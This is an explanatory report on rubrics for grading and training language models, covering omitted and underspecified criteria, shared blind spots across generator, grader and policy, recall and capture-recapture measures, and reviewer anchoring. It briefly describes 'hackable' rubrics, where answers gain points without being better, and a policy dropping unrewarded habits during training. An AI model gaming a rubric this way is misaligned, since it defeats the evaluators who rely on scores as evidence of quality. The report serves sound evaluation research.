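# Reducing shared blind spots in rubrics: independent expert drafting, criteria from several model families, and adversarial testing

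## What is a per-item rubric, and how does a blind spot come to be shared?

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to a task. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and developers of large language models now use them to grade open-ended work, such as medical advice or a legal memo, that a program cannot grade by comparing it with an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines such a rubric as one whose criteria are explicit, organised, separable from one another and open to independent checking.

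A per-item rubric is written for one question. Developers also write general principles, such as honesty or avoiding harm, that they apply to every question. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the two as the same kind of object, with the rubric adapted to its question.

Take an invented example. A man of 70 takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, because of an irregular heartbeat. He also takes simvastatin for his cholesterol. His doctor has prescribed a week of the antibiotic clarithromycin for a chest infection, and he asks a chatbot whether he can take all three together. A model might draft this rubric for grading the reply:

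| No. | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States that clarithromycin can strengthen the effect of warfarin and raise the risk of bleeding | 5 |
| 2 | Advises monitoring during the antibiotic course | 4 |
| 3 | Names signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 3 |
| 4 | Tells him not to stop warfarin without medical advice | 2 |
| 5 | Uses language a layperson can follow | 1 |

Another model, the grader, reads the reply and decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it. The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

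r = Σ wᵢbᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and bᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. A reply that meets criteria 1, 2 and 4 scores (5 + 4 + 2) / 15, or about 0.73. Some rubrics give faults negative weights. In that case, *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) divides by the sum of the positive weights only, so a reply that meets every positive criterion and has no faults still scores 1.

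Reinforcement learning uses this score as a reward. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to the same question, and the grader scores each one. In GRPO, a common variant, the training algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Shan and Shao give the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. If no criterion rewards checking a patient's other medicines, only the penalty helps preserve that habit, and the policy may lose it when dropping it makes room for content that earns points.

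### Rubrics as a training signal

Researchers first used per-item rubrics mostly to evaluate finished models. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used them as training rewards. The team, at the data company Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, write a rubric for each question, with 7.5 criteria on average. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 16 sampled answers per question, which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded.

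They tested the medical policy on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Their best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on a grader's ratings from 1 to 10 without a rubric. That variant gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating instead of using the formula above. This worked somewhat better than fixed weights but is harder to interpret. A generic list of criteria, the same for every question, did worse than per-item rubrics, and Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the list missing the requirements of particular questions.

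Gunjal and colleagues also set four requirements for a good rubric. It should be grounded in human expertise or a high-quality substitute. It should cover all the dimensions of a good answer, including frequent and dangerous errors. Its weights should reflect importance, and a grader should be able to check each criterion without outside knowledge. Expert grounding and full coverage are the hard ones to meet. Expert rubrics were scarce at this scale, so they gave the generator (the model that drafts the rubric) a reference answer to each question as a stand-in for the expert.

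Policies trained on rubrics drafted with a reference answer scored 35.9% on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, compared with 32.0% for rubrics drafted without one and 34.8% for physician-written rubrics. This test suggests that a good reference answer can replace much of the expert's work, but any errors in it carry over into the rubric. For example, one published rubric from the medical set awards 5 points for recommending about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over four hours. That figure comes straight from the reference answer, so if the reference is wrong, the rubric rewards the wrong dose.

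The model-written criteria for typical errors were also weak, since leaving them out of the rubrics made no difference to the trained policy's score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing useful error criteria requires anticipating how a model will fail, which often takes human intuition and domain knowledge.

### Two ways to write a rubric

In the more expensive procedure, experts write the criteria unaided. For PRBench, 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each of 1,100 tasks, with instructions that each set cover every aspect of a perfect response. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) banned language models at every stage for 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each expert wrote around 15 to 60 criteria per task and justified every one in writing. These unaided first drafts also had flaws, and reviewers marked 41.4%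 of the criteria as needing improvement.

Alternatively, a model drafts the rubric and an expert revises it. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for generating and refining rubrics automatically, recommends that experts always review the output, and adds that this still takes enormously less time than writing from scratch.

*Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks from ByteDance's research group Seed, illustrates the procedure. An expert first writes the task and a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafts a rubric from both. The same expert, or another annotator, expands the draft, usually to 15 to 40 criteria, and assigns the weights. At least one more expert in the field reviews the result and sends faulty criteria back until no issues remain. Senior experts also spot-check about 30% of the tasks.

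The two procedures are easy to confuse in the literature. Chen and colleagues list XpertBench under expert construction, next to PRBench and ProfBench, although a model wrote its first drafts. A rubric described as "expert-written" may therefore have started as a model's draft, so readers may need to check who wrote the first version.

### Omitted, underspecified and mistaken criteria

The warfarin rubric has two faults, though it looks sensible. One is an omitted criterion. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, and the combination can cause severe muscle damage, so the patient should stop simvastatin while he takes the antibiotic. No criterion covers this. A reply that meets all five criteria scores 15 out of 15 whether it gives the correct warning or tells him to carry on with simvastatin as usual, so training rewards both replies equally.

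Criterion 2 is underspecified. The patient needs a blood clotting test within days of starting the antibiotic, but a reply that tells him to check his blood pressure at home also "advises monitoring", so a literal grader will pass it. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates the same two faults with a missing essential criterion that leaves a factual error unchecked and a criterion worded so loosely that an incorrect response passes.

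A mistaken criterion is present and clear, but wrong. Suppose criterion 4 read "Tells him to stop warfarin until he finishes the antibiotic". The rubric would then reward advice that raises his risk of a stroke, and correct replies would lose two points.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) draws finer distinctions, listing nine ways in which a rubric fails. Its "missing criteria" are omissions. Subjective wording and claims that a grader cannot verify account for much of what this report calls underspecified, and "misaligned" and "rigid" criteria are mistaken ones. A rubric is "hackable" when an answer can gain points without being better. The remaining three (bundled requirements, duplicates and badly set weights) mainly distort the total score.

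Omissions are harder to see than the other faults. A reviewer can catch loose wording or a false claim by reading the line that contains it, but Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, place missing criteria among the faults that one can assess only across a whole rubric. They had five models look for faults in the rubrics of HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations whose criteria physicians wrote and vetted. By majority vote, the models found a missing criterion in 89.1% of the conversations. The models disagreed widely about where the faults lay, so the figure is a poor count of real omissions, but it is still a reason not to assume that a rubric is complete because physicians wrote it.

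Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give a spreadsheet example in *RubricCraft*. A user asks for a column of totals and wants the other sheets left alone. Three criteria seem to cover the request: the column exists, the numbers are right, and no other sheet has changed. One attempt fills the column with live formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. Both get full marks for the column, although only the formulas will update when the data change. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that a reader can see such gaps only by checking the rubric against attempts that differ. That seems too strong for a reader who already has the requirement in mind, as a pharmacist would notice at once that the simvastatin warning was missing. It does hold for a reader who would never have thought of the requirement, and such readers are the problem when every stage of the process has the same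 gap.

### How a blind spot comes to be shared

A blind spot is a requirement that matters for the task but that an author does not think to include. It does little harm if someone else adds the requirement. It becomes shared when everyone who writes or checks the rubric misses the same requirement, which can happen in three ways.

**The reviewer is anchored on the draft.** Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgment. An expert who is given a list of twenty criteria tends to ask whether those twenty are right, whereas an expert starting from scratch has to ask what a good answer needs. Review instructions can reinforce this. The second expert in XpertBench checks each criterion's factual validity, clarity, atomicity (one requirement per criterion) and weight, all of which are properties of criteria already in the draft. The final validation in PRBench had the same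 limit, even though no model had drafted the rubrics. Independent experts marked each existing criterion "agree" or "disagree" and agreed 93.9% of the time, but these marks could not show that a criterion was missing.

Reviewed rubrics stay close to their drafts. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025) examined 50 model-drafted rubrics for judging software fixes, which human developers then revised. The median revision amounted to 14% of the draft, and no draft needed a complete rewrite. Either anchoring or good drafts would produce small edits like these, so the size of the edits does not show which was the cause.

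**Several generators learned from similar data.** A second or third model helps only where its gaps differ from those of the first. Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, and if that text seldom mentions a requirement, all of them may leave it out. Chen and colleagues report that model-written rubrics share a tendency to favour surface features, such as format and length, and to neglect unstated constraints, such as safety and whether a task is feasible.

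Agreement between models can even introduce an error into the rubric. Hasanbeig and colleagues revised rubrics by comparing attempts from three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. They took a conflict between the rubric and most of the attempts as a sign that the rubric might be wrong. This was often right, and on 11 of the 19 tasks that agents audited, the benchmark's own reference solution turned out to be wrong. But the agents judged four of the 19 revisions harmful, and the harm included accepting a mistake that all three models had made.

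**Generator, grader and policy have the same gap.** The grader applies only the criteria it receives, so it will not add a missing one, though it can sometimes compensate for a vague one. A grader with a good grasp of warfarin might interpret "monitoring" as a clotting test and fail the reply about blood pressure, whereas a grader with the generator's gap would pass it. If the policy has the gap too, none of its sampled answers mentions simvastatin, so comparing them does not reveal the missing criterion.

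Such overlaps are common. Gunjal and colleagues used OpenAI models for both the generator and the grader, although their policy came from another developer and they had physicians' rubrics as an outside check. Wang and colleagues describe a more extreme case in DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of research tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers, and no human expert verified the criteria. The same model scored above 97%, by far the best result. Some of that may be because the grader favored answers that resembled the reference, and the score alone can't distinguish this effect from a shared blind spot.

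Three methods are meant to prevent blind spots from being shared in these ways. In independent drafting, experts write their own criteria before they see any model's draft, so that the draft cannot anchor them. In multi-family drafting, models from different developers each draft a rubric, and a person or another model merges the drafts, in the hope that one draft includes criteria another lacks. In adversarial testing, a person or a model searches for a wrong answer that satisfies every criterion, and the rubric's author then adds or tightens a criterion so that the answer fails.

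## How can missing criteria be counted?

Counting omissions requires a list of what the rubric should contain. Researchers usually take a reference rubric, which an expert wrote for the same task, and compare the generated rubric with it. Recall is the share of reference criteria that the generated rubric also contains, and it is the usual estimate of coverage. Precision is the share of generated criteria that correspond to something in the reference. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

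R = matched reference criteria / all reference criteria

P = matched generated criteria / all generated criteria

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a pharmacist writes six criteria for the warfarin question.

| Pharmacist's criterion | Closest criterion in the model's draft | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Clarithromycin strengthens warfarin | No. 1, the same point | Yes |
| Blood clotting test within days of starting the antibiotic | No. 2, "advises monitoring" | Depends on the rule |
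| Signs of bleeding that need urgent care | No. 3, the same point | Yes |
| Do not stop warfarin without medical advice | No. 4, the same point | Yes |
| Stop simvastatin during the course | None | No |
| Report muscle pain or dark urine at once | None | No |

The model's fifth criterion, on plain language, matches nothing in the pharmacist's rubric. If "advises monitoring" does not count as a match for the clotting test, recall is 3/6, precision is 3/5 and F1 is about 0.55. If it does count, recall is 4/6, precision is 4/5 and F1 is about 0.73.

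### Matching criteria with a model

A benchmark can contain thousands of criteria, so researchers usually have a language model match them, under rules that vary between studies. *RubricRAG* (2026), which drafts rubrics using retrieved domain knowledge, has a model rate the similarity of every pair of criteria from 0 to 9. Each reference criterion keeps its best rating, and recall is the average of these ratings divided by 9. Under this rule, an omitted criterion rarely scores 0. The simvastatin criterion might get a 3 against criterion 1, because both concern an interaction with clarithromycin, and would then count as a third of a match. *RubricRAG* therefore also defines a second measure, the share of reference criteria whose best rating falls below a chosen threshold, which is closer to a count of omissions.

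*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) uses a looser rule, in which a model reads both rubrics and rates recall and precision from 0 to 10 for each rubric as a whole, without pairing individual criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest of these rules. Two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers, so "advises monitoring" would not match the clotting test.

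The rule for matching criteria can change the result severalfold. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared the same generated and expert rubrics using differently worded matching prompts. F1 ranged from about 0.5 to 0.1 and was lowest when a match required one criterion to logically entail the other. The similarity threshold matters as much. Of the criteria that Anthropic's Opus-5 wrote and the tested answers already met, 69% had a similarity of at least 3 to some expert criterion, but only 22% reached 7.

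A recall figure therefore means little without its matching rule, and figures from studies with different rules are not comparable. The matching model also makes mistakes. Experts who checked 200 of its RubricBench matches by hand agreed with 79% of them. Recall also usually gives the simvastatin warning the same weight as a point about tone, and it does not show whether a missing requirement was overlooked or deliberately left out.

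### RubricBench

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers to requests in chat, instruction following, science, coding and safety. Each pair has a human label for the better answer. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the rubrics have four to six criteria.

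The team then compared the output of five rubric-generation methods with these references.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Generated criteria matching no reference criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

CheckEval, the best method, still missed nearly half of the human criteria. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it did best because it starts from general criteria that people wrote. Not all of these misses are omissions, because under such a strict rule an underspecified criterion like "advises monitoring" lowers recall just as a missing one does.

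Omitting a criterion can change which answer a judge prefers. In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for the MongoDB database system and handles all cases. No short program can do that. The human rubric requires the answer to acknowledge this and to state which queries it supports. The model's rubric treats "all cases" as a requirement and calls for particular software libraries and design patterns. A judge using the human rubric prefers an answer that acknowledges the limit and handles a subset of queries, but with the model's rubric, the judge prefers a partial converter presented as complete.

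Another user asks for the savings on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic with an invented rate. In both cases, the model's rubric doesn't check whether the request can be answered as it stands.

To measure the overall effect, Zhang and colleagues had seven models pick the better answer in each pair, with each model using either its own rubric or the human one. Accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubrics. DeepSeek-v3.2, for instance, went from 57.8% to 84.9%. Human judges also did better with human rubrics. On 100 of the pairs, they were right 92% of the time with those and 61% with rubrics from Google's Gemini.

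The gap was widest on safety, where DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 31.3% to 95.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so its own rubrics led it to the wrong answer more often than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of criteria requiring a refusal.

Sampling more rubrics from the same model did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. The model may leave out the same requirements each time, although extra irrelevant criteria could also explain the result.

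The gap of 22 to 28 points is probably larger than omissions alone would produce on ordinary work, because generated rubrics also contain unnecessary and overly rigid criteria, and the pairs were chosen to mislead. The models date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### Coverage and preference accuracy

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) found that covering more of the expert's criteria helped a judge pick the better answer on one kind of task but not on another. They trained a small model to write rubrics from the request alone and tested it on the chat and instruction-following parts of RubricBench, where each request has about six expert criteria.

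In instruction following, the judge picked the better answer in 37.0% of pairs when the generated rubric covered none of the expert criteria, 63.6% when it covered two, and 72.0% when it covered three. In chat, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% regardless of how many of them the rubric covered.

The difference may arise because instruction-following requests often contain explicit demands, such as a word limit, and the better answer is the one that meets them. Preferences between chat answers may depend more on qualities that a short list does not capture. The trend on instruction following comes from only 123 requests. It also does not prove that coverage caused the higher accuracy, since plainly stated requirements are probably easier both to include in a rubric and to judge.

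Preference accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring coverage. In a later stage of training, Liu and Wang used reinforcement learning to reward the generator whenever its rubric gave the preferred answer the higher score. Recall on instruction following fell from 47.2% to 39.2%, while preference accuracy rose from 61.0% to 62.1%. On chat, recall fell from 31.1% to 27.4% and preference accuracy barely changed. More general criteria, such as accuracy, replaced the lost ones, which included explicit requirements such as writing the whole answer in Spanish.

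The reward encouraged this because a rubric received no reward when two answers tied, and a yes-or-no requirement that both answers meet does not help separate them. Such a requirement still matters when the rubric is used to train a policy, because the policy may stop meeting it once it is no longer rewarded for doing so. A developer who monitors only preference accuracy would not notice that the criterion had disappeared.

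### Interventional transfer

For training, what matters is whether an answer that satisfies the generated rubric is also better by the expert's standard. Skalnes and colleagues test this by editing answers, a method they call interventional transfer:

1. A model answers a question, and a grader marks the answer against both the generated rubric and the expert rubric.
2. The same model edits its answer to meet every criterion of the generated rubric, changing as little as possible.
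3. The grader marks the edited answer against the expert rubric.
4. The researchers divide the net gain in expert criteria by the number that the original answer failed.

As a formula:

Q = (expert criteria met after the edit − expert criteria met before) / expert criteria failed before

Suppose a reply to the warfarin question mentions the interaction with clarithromycin and tells the patient not to stop warfarin, but fails the pharmacist's other four criteria. To satisfy the model's draft, an editor adds the signs of bleeding and a general remark about monitoring. The reply now meets one of the four criteria it had failed, so Q is 1/4. It still lacks the clotting test and both points about simvastatin.

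The method also works in other directions. The editor can make the answer fail every criterion instead, and the two rubrics can swap roles.

Skalnes and colleagues applied it to 105 HealthBench questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra wrote and edited the answers. Opus-5 and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, generated the rubrics.

| Edit to the answer | Rubric used to measure the effect | Result |
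|---|---|---|
| Meet every generated criterion | Expert | Opus-5: gained 11% of the failed criteria; the other two: no significant gain |
| Meet every expert criterion | Generated | Significant gain only on Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |
| Fail every generated criterion | Expert | Lost 55–70% of the criteria met before |
| Fail every expert criterion | Generated | Lost 40–65% of the criteria met before |

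Even with the best generator, an answer written to satisfy the whole generated rubric closed only about a ninth of its gap to the physicians' standard. Older measures, such as F1 and the correlation between rubric scores, did not show how small this gain was. On the same data, they all fell between 0.3 and 0.75, which suggests rubrics of moderate quality.

The large losses in the bottom two rows are less informative than they look, because making an answer fail the whole generated rubric cut it to 42% of its original length on average, and removing that much will hurt an answer on almost any rubric. Edits for a single criterion are a fairer test, since even the damaging ones left about 92% of the text. When such an edit made an answer meet a generated criterion it had failed, no expert criterion improved in 82–87% of cases. When it made an answer fail a generated criterion it had met, no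 expert criterion got worse in 47–57% of cases. Damage therefore still carried over to the expert criteria more often than improvement did, though by a smaller margin.

A likely explanation is that a strong model already meets the obvious requirements, which both rubrics contain, so the criteria it still fails are mostly those on which the rubrics differ. The similarity ratings support this. Generated criteria that the original answers met had an average similarity of about 4.5 out of 9 to their closest expert criterion, compared with about 3.5 for those the answers failed.

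This may also be why Gunjal and colleagues could improve a policy's HealthBench score by training it on generated rubrics. Their policy was a much weaker model and probably still had many of the shared requirements to learn. If so, omissions do more harm as policies improve. However, a single edit only roughly approximates training, which changes a policy over thousands of answers.

### What an expert reference leaves out

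Recall and interventional transfer both use the expert's rubric as the standard. If the expert's and the model's rubrics both omit simvastatin, recall can still be 100%, and the omission goes unnoticed. If only the model's rubric includes it, that correct criterion lowers the model's precision.

The references in RubricBench are incomplete by design. Zhang and colleagues asked for essential conditions rather than an exhaustive list, and the reviewer kept only criteria that had consensus. Some of the generated criteria that matched no reference, which they call hallucinations, may therefore be legitimate requirements. Recall may also overstate true coverage, because requirements that two people agree on are probably easier for a model to generate.

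High agreement between experts does not show that a reference is complete. Akyürek and colleagues required each PRBench rubric to be "collectively exhaustive", but their validity check found 93.9% agreement only on the criteria already present. Deleting the most important criterion from a rubric would hardly change that figure.

An experiment by Aich and colleagues shows the same problem. They deleted half of the criteria from each of 60 expert rubrics and had a language model play a panel of five experts, who judged whether each remaining criterion was essential. The panel's ratings held steady because the remaining criteria were as good as before. The drop in the number of criteria reveals an omission only to someone who knows how many there should be.

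### Estimating what both authors missed

Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish are in a lake but can catch only some of them. They use a method called capture-recapture, which estimates the total from the overlap between two catches. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to an 1896 study of fish migrating into a Danish fjord and note that it works whenever at least two searchers look for the same limited set of things. Other researchers have used it to estimate how many faults software contains and how many relevant articles exist on a topic, according to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018).

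For rubrics, let N be the unknown number of criteria that a task needs. An expert lists n₁ of them, a model lists n₂, and m appear on both lists. The expert has found a share n₁/N of all the needed criteria. If the two lists are independent and every criterion is equally easy to find, the expert should also have found about the same share of the model's list:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N

Rearranging gives the estimate:

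N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

If the expert lists 12 criteria and the model lists 15, with 9 in common, the estimated total N is 12 × 15 / 9 = 20. The merged list has 12 + 15 − 9 = 18 criteria, so about two are missing from both.

| | Model listed it | Model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert listed it** | 9 | 3 |
| **Expert missed it** | 6 | about 2 (estimated) |

The estimated number of criteria that both authors missed is the number only one author found times the number only the other found, divided by the number both found. Here that is 3 × 6 / 9 = 2. If each author finds many criteria that the other missed, there are probably more that both missed.

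The calculation depends heavily on how people collect and match the lists, as some variations on the example show.

| Situation | n₁ | n₂ | m | Estimated N | Merged list | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 12 | 15 | 9 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Expert has seen the model's draft | 15 | 15 | 13 | 17.3 | 17 | 0.3 |
| Stricter matching rule | 12 | 15 | 6 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Five of the model's own criteria turn out to be unnecessary | 12 | 10 | 9 | 13.3 | 13 | 0.3 |

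An expert who has seen the draft repeats much of it, which increases the overlap and makes the rubric look complete. If the task needs 20 criteria, this merged list lacks three, compared with two under independent drafting, yet the estimated number of missing criteria is close to zero.

The matching rule affects this estimate as much as it affects recall. A strict rule finds fewer matches, so it counts some differences in wording as missing criteria. Unnecessary criteria also inflate the estimate, so someone has to remove them before counting.

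Even when everything else is right, the estimate for a single rubric is rough. If chance made the overlap 8 instead of 9, the estimated number of missing criteria would rise to 3.5, and an overlap of 10 would lower it to 1. Adding up the counts from many tasks gives a steadier average. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that the method needs only such totals when two inspectors look for defects in a batch of items. Webster and Kemp found that a widely used 1951 version of the formula often underestimates the total.

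### Shared blind spots in the estimate

Shared blind spots bias the estimate even when the expert and the model draft independently. Suppose the task needs five more criteria that neither would ever think of. The true total is then 25, but the two lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate remains 20.

The bias also appears when some criteria are merely hard to think of. Suppose a task needs 20 criteria, 10 obvious and 10 obscure. The expert and the model work independently, and each has a 90% chance of listing each obvious criterion and a 20% chance of listing each obscure one. On average, each lists 9 + 2 = 11 criteria, and they share 8.1 + 0.4 = 8.5. The estimated total is 11 × 11 / 8.5, or about 14.2. The merged list has 13.5 criteria on average, so the estimated number missing is about 0.7, when the real number is 6.5. The obvious criteria produce most of the overlap, which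 makes both searches look more thorough than they were.

The estimate can also be too high. If the expert concentrates on clinical content and the model on clarity and tone, their lists overlap little even if together they cover almost everything. When two authors tend to think of the same things, the estimate is too low. A large estimate of missing criteria is then a good reason to keep looking, but a small one does not show that the rubric is complete.

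Using more lists does not remove this limit if their authors share the same gaps. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies a related estimate, based on how many items appear exactly once and how many appear twice, to repeated samples from language models. According to the paper, the result covers only items that its sampling process could still find, and leaves out any that such a process could never find.

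## Does it help if experts write criteria before seeing a model's draft?

Independent drafting probably helps, but the evidence comes from related tasks, such as reading X-rays and labelling text. No published experiment seems to have assigned some experts to write a rubric before seeing a model's draft and others to write it afterwards.

### The procedure

A workable version has six steps:

1. The expert receives the task and a note on who will read the answer. Sample answers, a model's reference answer and chatbots are all off limits.
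2. The expert lists what a good answer must contain and what would make an answer harmful or useless. The wording can be rough at this stage, because the aim is coverage.
3. The expert locks the list, so that any later change leaves a record.
4. A model drafts a rubric from the same task without access to the expert's list.
5. The expert compares the two lists and either adds or rejects each criterion that only the model wrote, giving a reason. The expert may also reword or withdraw their own criteria, again with a reason.
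6. The expert records where each criterion came from.

Suppose the pharmacist locks her six criteria for the warfarin question and then compares them with the model's five. The record might look like this:

| Criterion | Origin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clarithromycin strengthens warfarin | Both | Keep |
| Blood clotting test within days of starting the antibiotic | Pharmacist (the model wrote "advises monitoring") | Keep her wording, because checking blood pressure at home would satisfy the model's |
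| Signs of bleeding that need urgent care | Both | Keep |
| Do not stop warfarin without medical advice | Both | Keep |
| Stop simvastatin during the course | Pharmacist | Keep |
| Report muscle pain or dark urine at once | Pharmacist | Keep |
| Language a layperson can follow | Model | Add, because the reader is a patient |
| When to restart simvastatin | Pharmacist, after seeing the draft | Add, because he might otherwise stay off it |

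She thought of the last criterion only while comparing the lists. It belongs in the rubric but not in a capture-recapture estimate, which requires independently written lists.

If she had edited the model's five-line draft instead, she would probably have tightened "advises monitoring", because the loose wording was in front of her. She would have added simvastatin only if she had stopped to ask what the list lacked. Otherwise, the finished rubric would not have shown that simvastatin was missing. When two people or models write separate lists, a gap in one shows up as a criterion that only the other wrote.

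XpertBench falls in between. Its experts write a reference answer before seeing the model's draft, so they have already thought about the content. But a requirement they left out of the answer may well be missing from the draft too.

Some data-labelling teams already collect human judgments first. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) labelled short sentences in 11 languages for what they reveal about the speaker, such as age group or diet. Annotators judged each sentence before considering any model output, and a senior expert later reviewed some of the cases where the model disagreed. Gao and colleagues chose this order to reduce anchoring but did not test whether it made a difference.

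### Why reviewers miss what is absent

Omissions are a common fault in documents that models draft. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54–86% of all errors. In the paper's own audit of three commercial products, which used a stricter standard, omissions made up 23.1%.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, uses legal drafting to explain why reviewers have trouble catching omissions. A lawyer can check a fabricated citation by looking it up in a database. When a draft leaves out a binding precedent, there is nothing to look up, and Williams argues that the lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the research. An experienced lawyer might still notice that a famous case is missing, but only by recalling what the document should contain, which is a small part of redoing the research.

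People editing a draft tend to work on the text that is already there. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* finds that clinicians often correct details such as names and dosages, and reorganise or condense passages. This kind of editing can be very effective against errors visible in the text. *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also says that omissions may be harder to find than mistakes in the text.

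However, one experiment found no such difference. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. So people may be no worse at noticing omissions than factual errors. But the physicians missed most faults of both kinds, which is reason enough not to rely on review alone.

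Models, by contrast, are much worse at finding omissions than at finding other errors. Fox and colleagues tested this on 495 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair had a complete note and a copy with one fault. In 293 copies, the fault was a missing fact that the consultation had established, and in 202 it was something added or altered. Eight versions of a model judge then compared each note with the transcript.

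The judges rated the faulty copy lower in 79–94% of pairs when content had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing. These figures count ties as half, and guessing would give 50%.

Telling a judge to look for missing information helped little. Two of the versions given this instruction flagged 40–42% of the notes that had an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes. Asking a model whether a rubric lacks anything may likewise produce complaints even when the rubric has no gap.

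Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question about what is missing gives a model no text to examine. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the scoring judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
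| One prompt that asks for both steps | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Independent drafting works on the same principle, since the expert makes a list before looking for gaps in the draft. Even with a list, the models missed most omissions. The two-step method also missed most false content, flagging only 3 of 20 notes with added or altered facts on a smaller test set. So an expert who writes a list first still has to check the model's criteria for mistakes.

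Other models may do better than the eight judges, which ran with reasoning switched off. A judge from Google's Gemini family, whose reasoning cannot be switched off entirely, flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the complete notes when it did not make a list. It still flagged far more of the notes with added or altered content (90.9%).

Rubrics are also a harder case than clinical notes. A model can list the facts that belong in a note by reading the transcript, but the warfarin question has no such source document. A model that does not connect clarithromycin with simvastatin will leave the warning off both its checklist and its rubric, so someone who knows about the interaction has to write the checklist.

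### What a model's suggestions do to human judgment

One experiment has tested whether it matters when experts see an AI's assessment. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw an AI tool's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing the assessment and could then revise it.

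| | Saw the AI's assessment with the image | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| The same, for critical findings | 67% | 65% |
| The same, for non-critical findings | 76% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The overall difference of six percentage points is modest, and with so few participants it could be chance (p = 0.07). A second analysis gives stronger evidence of anchoring. The tool marked a finding with a red triangle once its confidence reached 60%. Crossing that threshold made radiologists about 24 percentage points more likely to report the finding if they saw the assessment from the start, but 11 points more likely if they had answered first. The tool's confidence was nearly the same just above and just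 below the threshold, so the marker itself probably influenced the radiologists.

Almost all the anchoring occurred on findings not critical to the animal's health. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists took more care over the critical ones. Experts reviewing a draft rubric might likewise resist it on the most dangerous points but follow it on lesser ones.

The experiment may understate the effect of a draft rubric, though. Every radiologist worked through the same 33 findings, so the tool could influence their answers but not which questions they considered, whereas a draft rubric can influence both.

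Earlier experiments with lay participants had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which people who answered before seeing advice relied less on it when it was wrong, but they found no anchoring in their own previous study. Nobody seems to have directly replicated the veterinary experiment.

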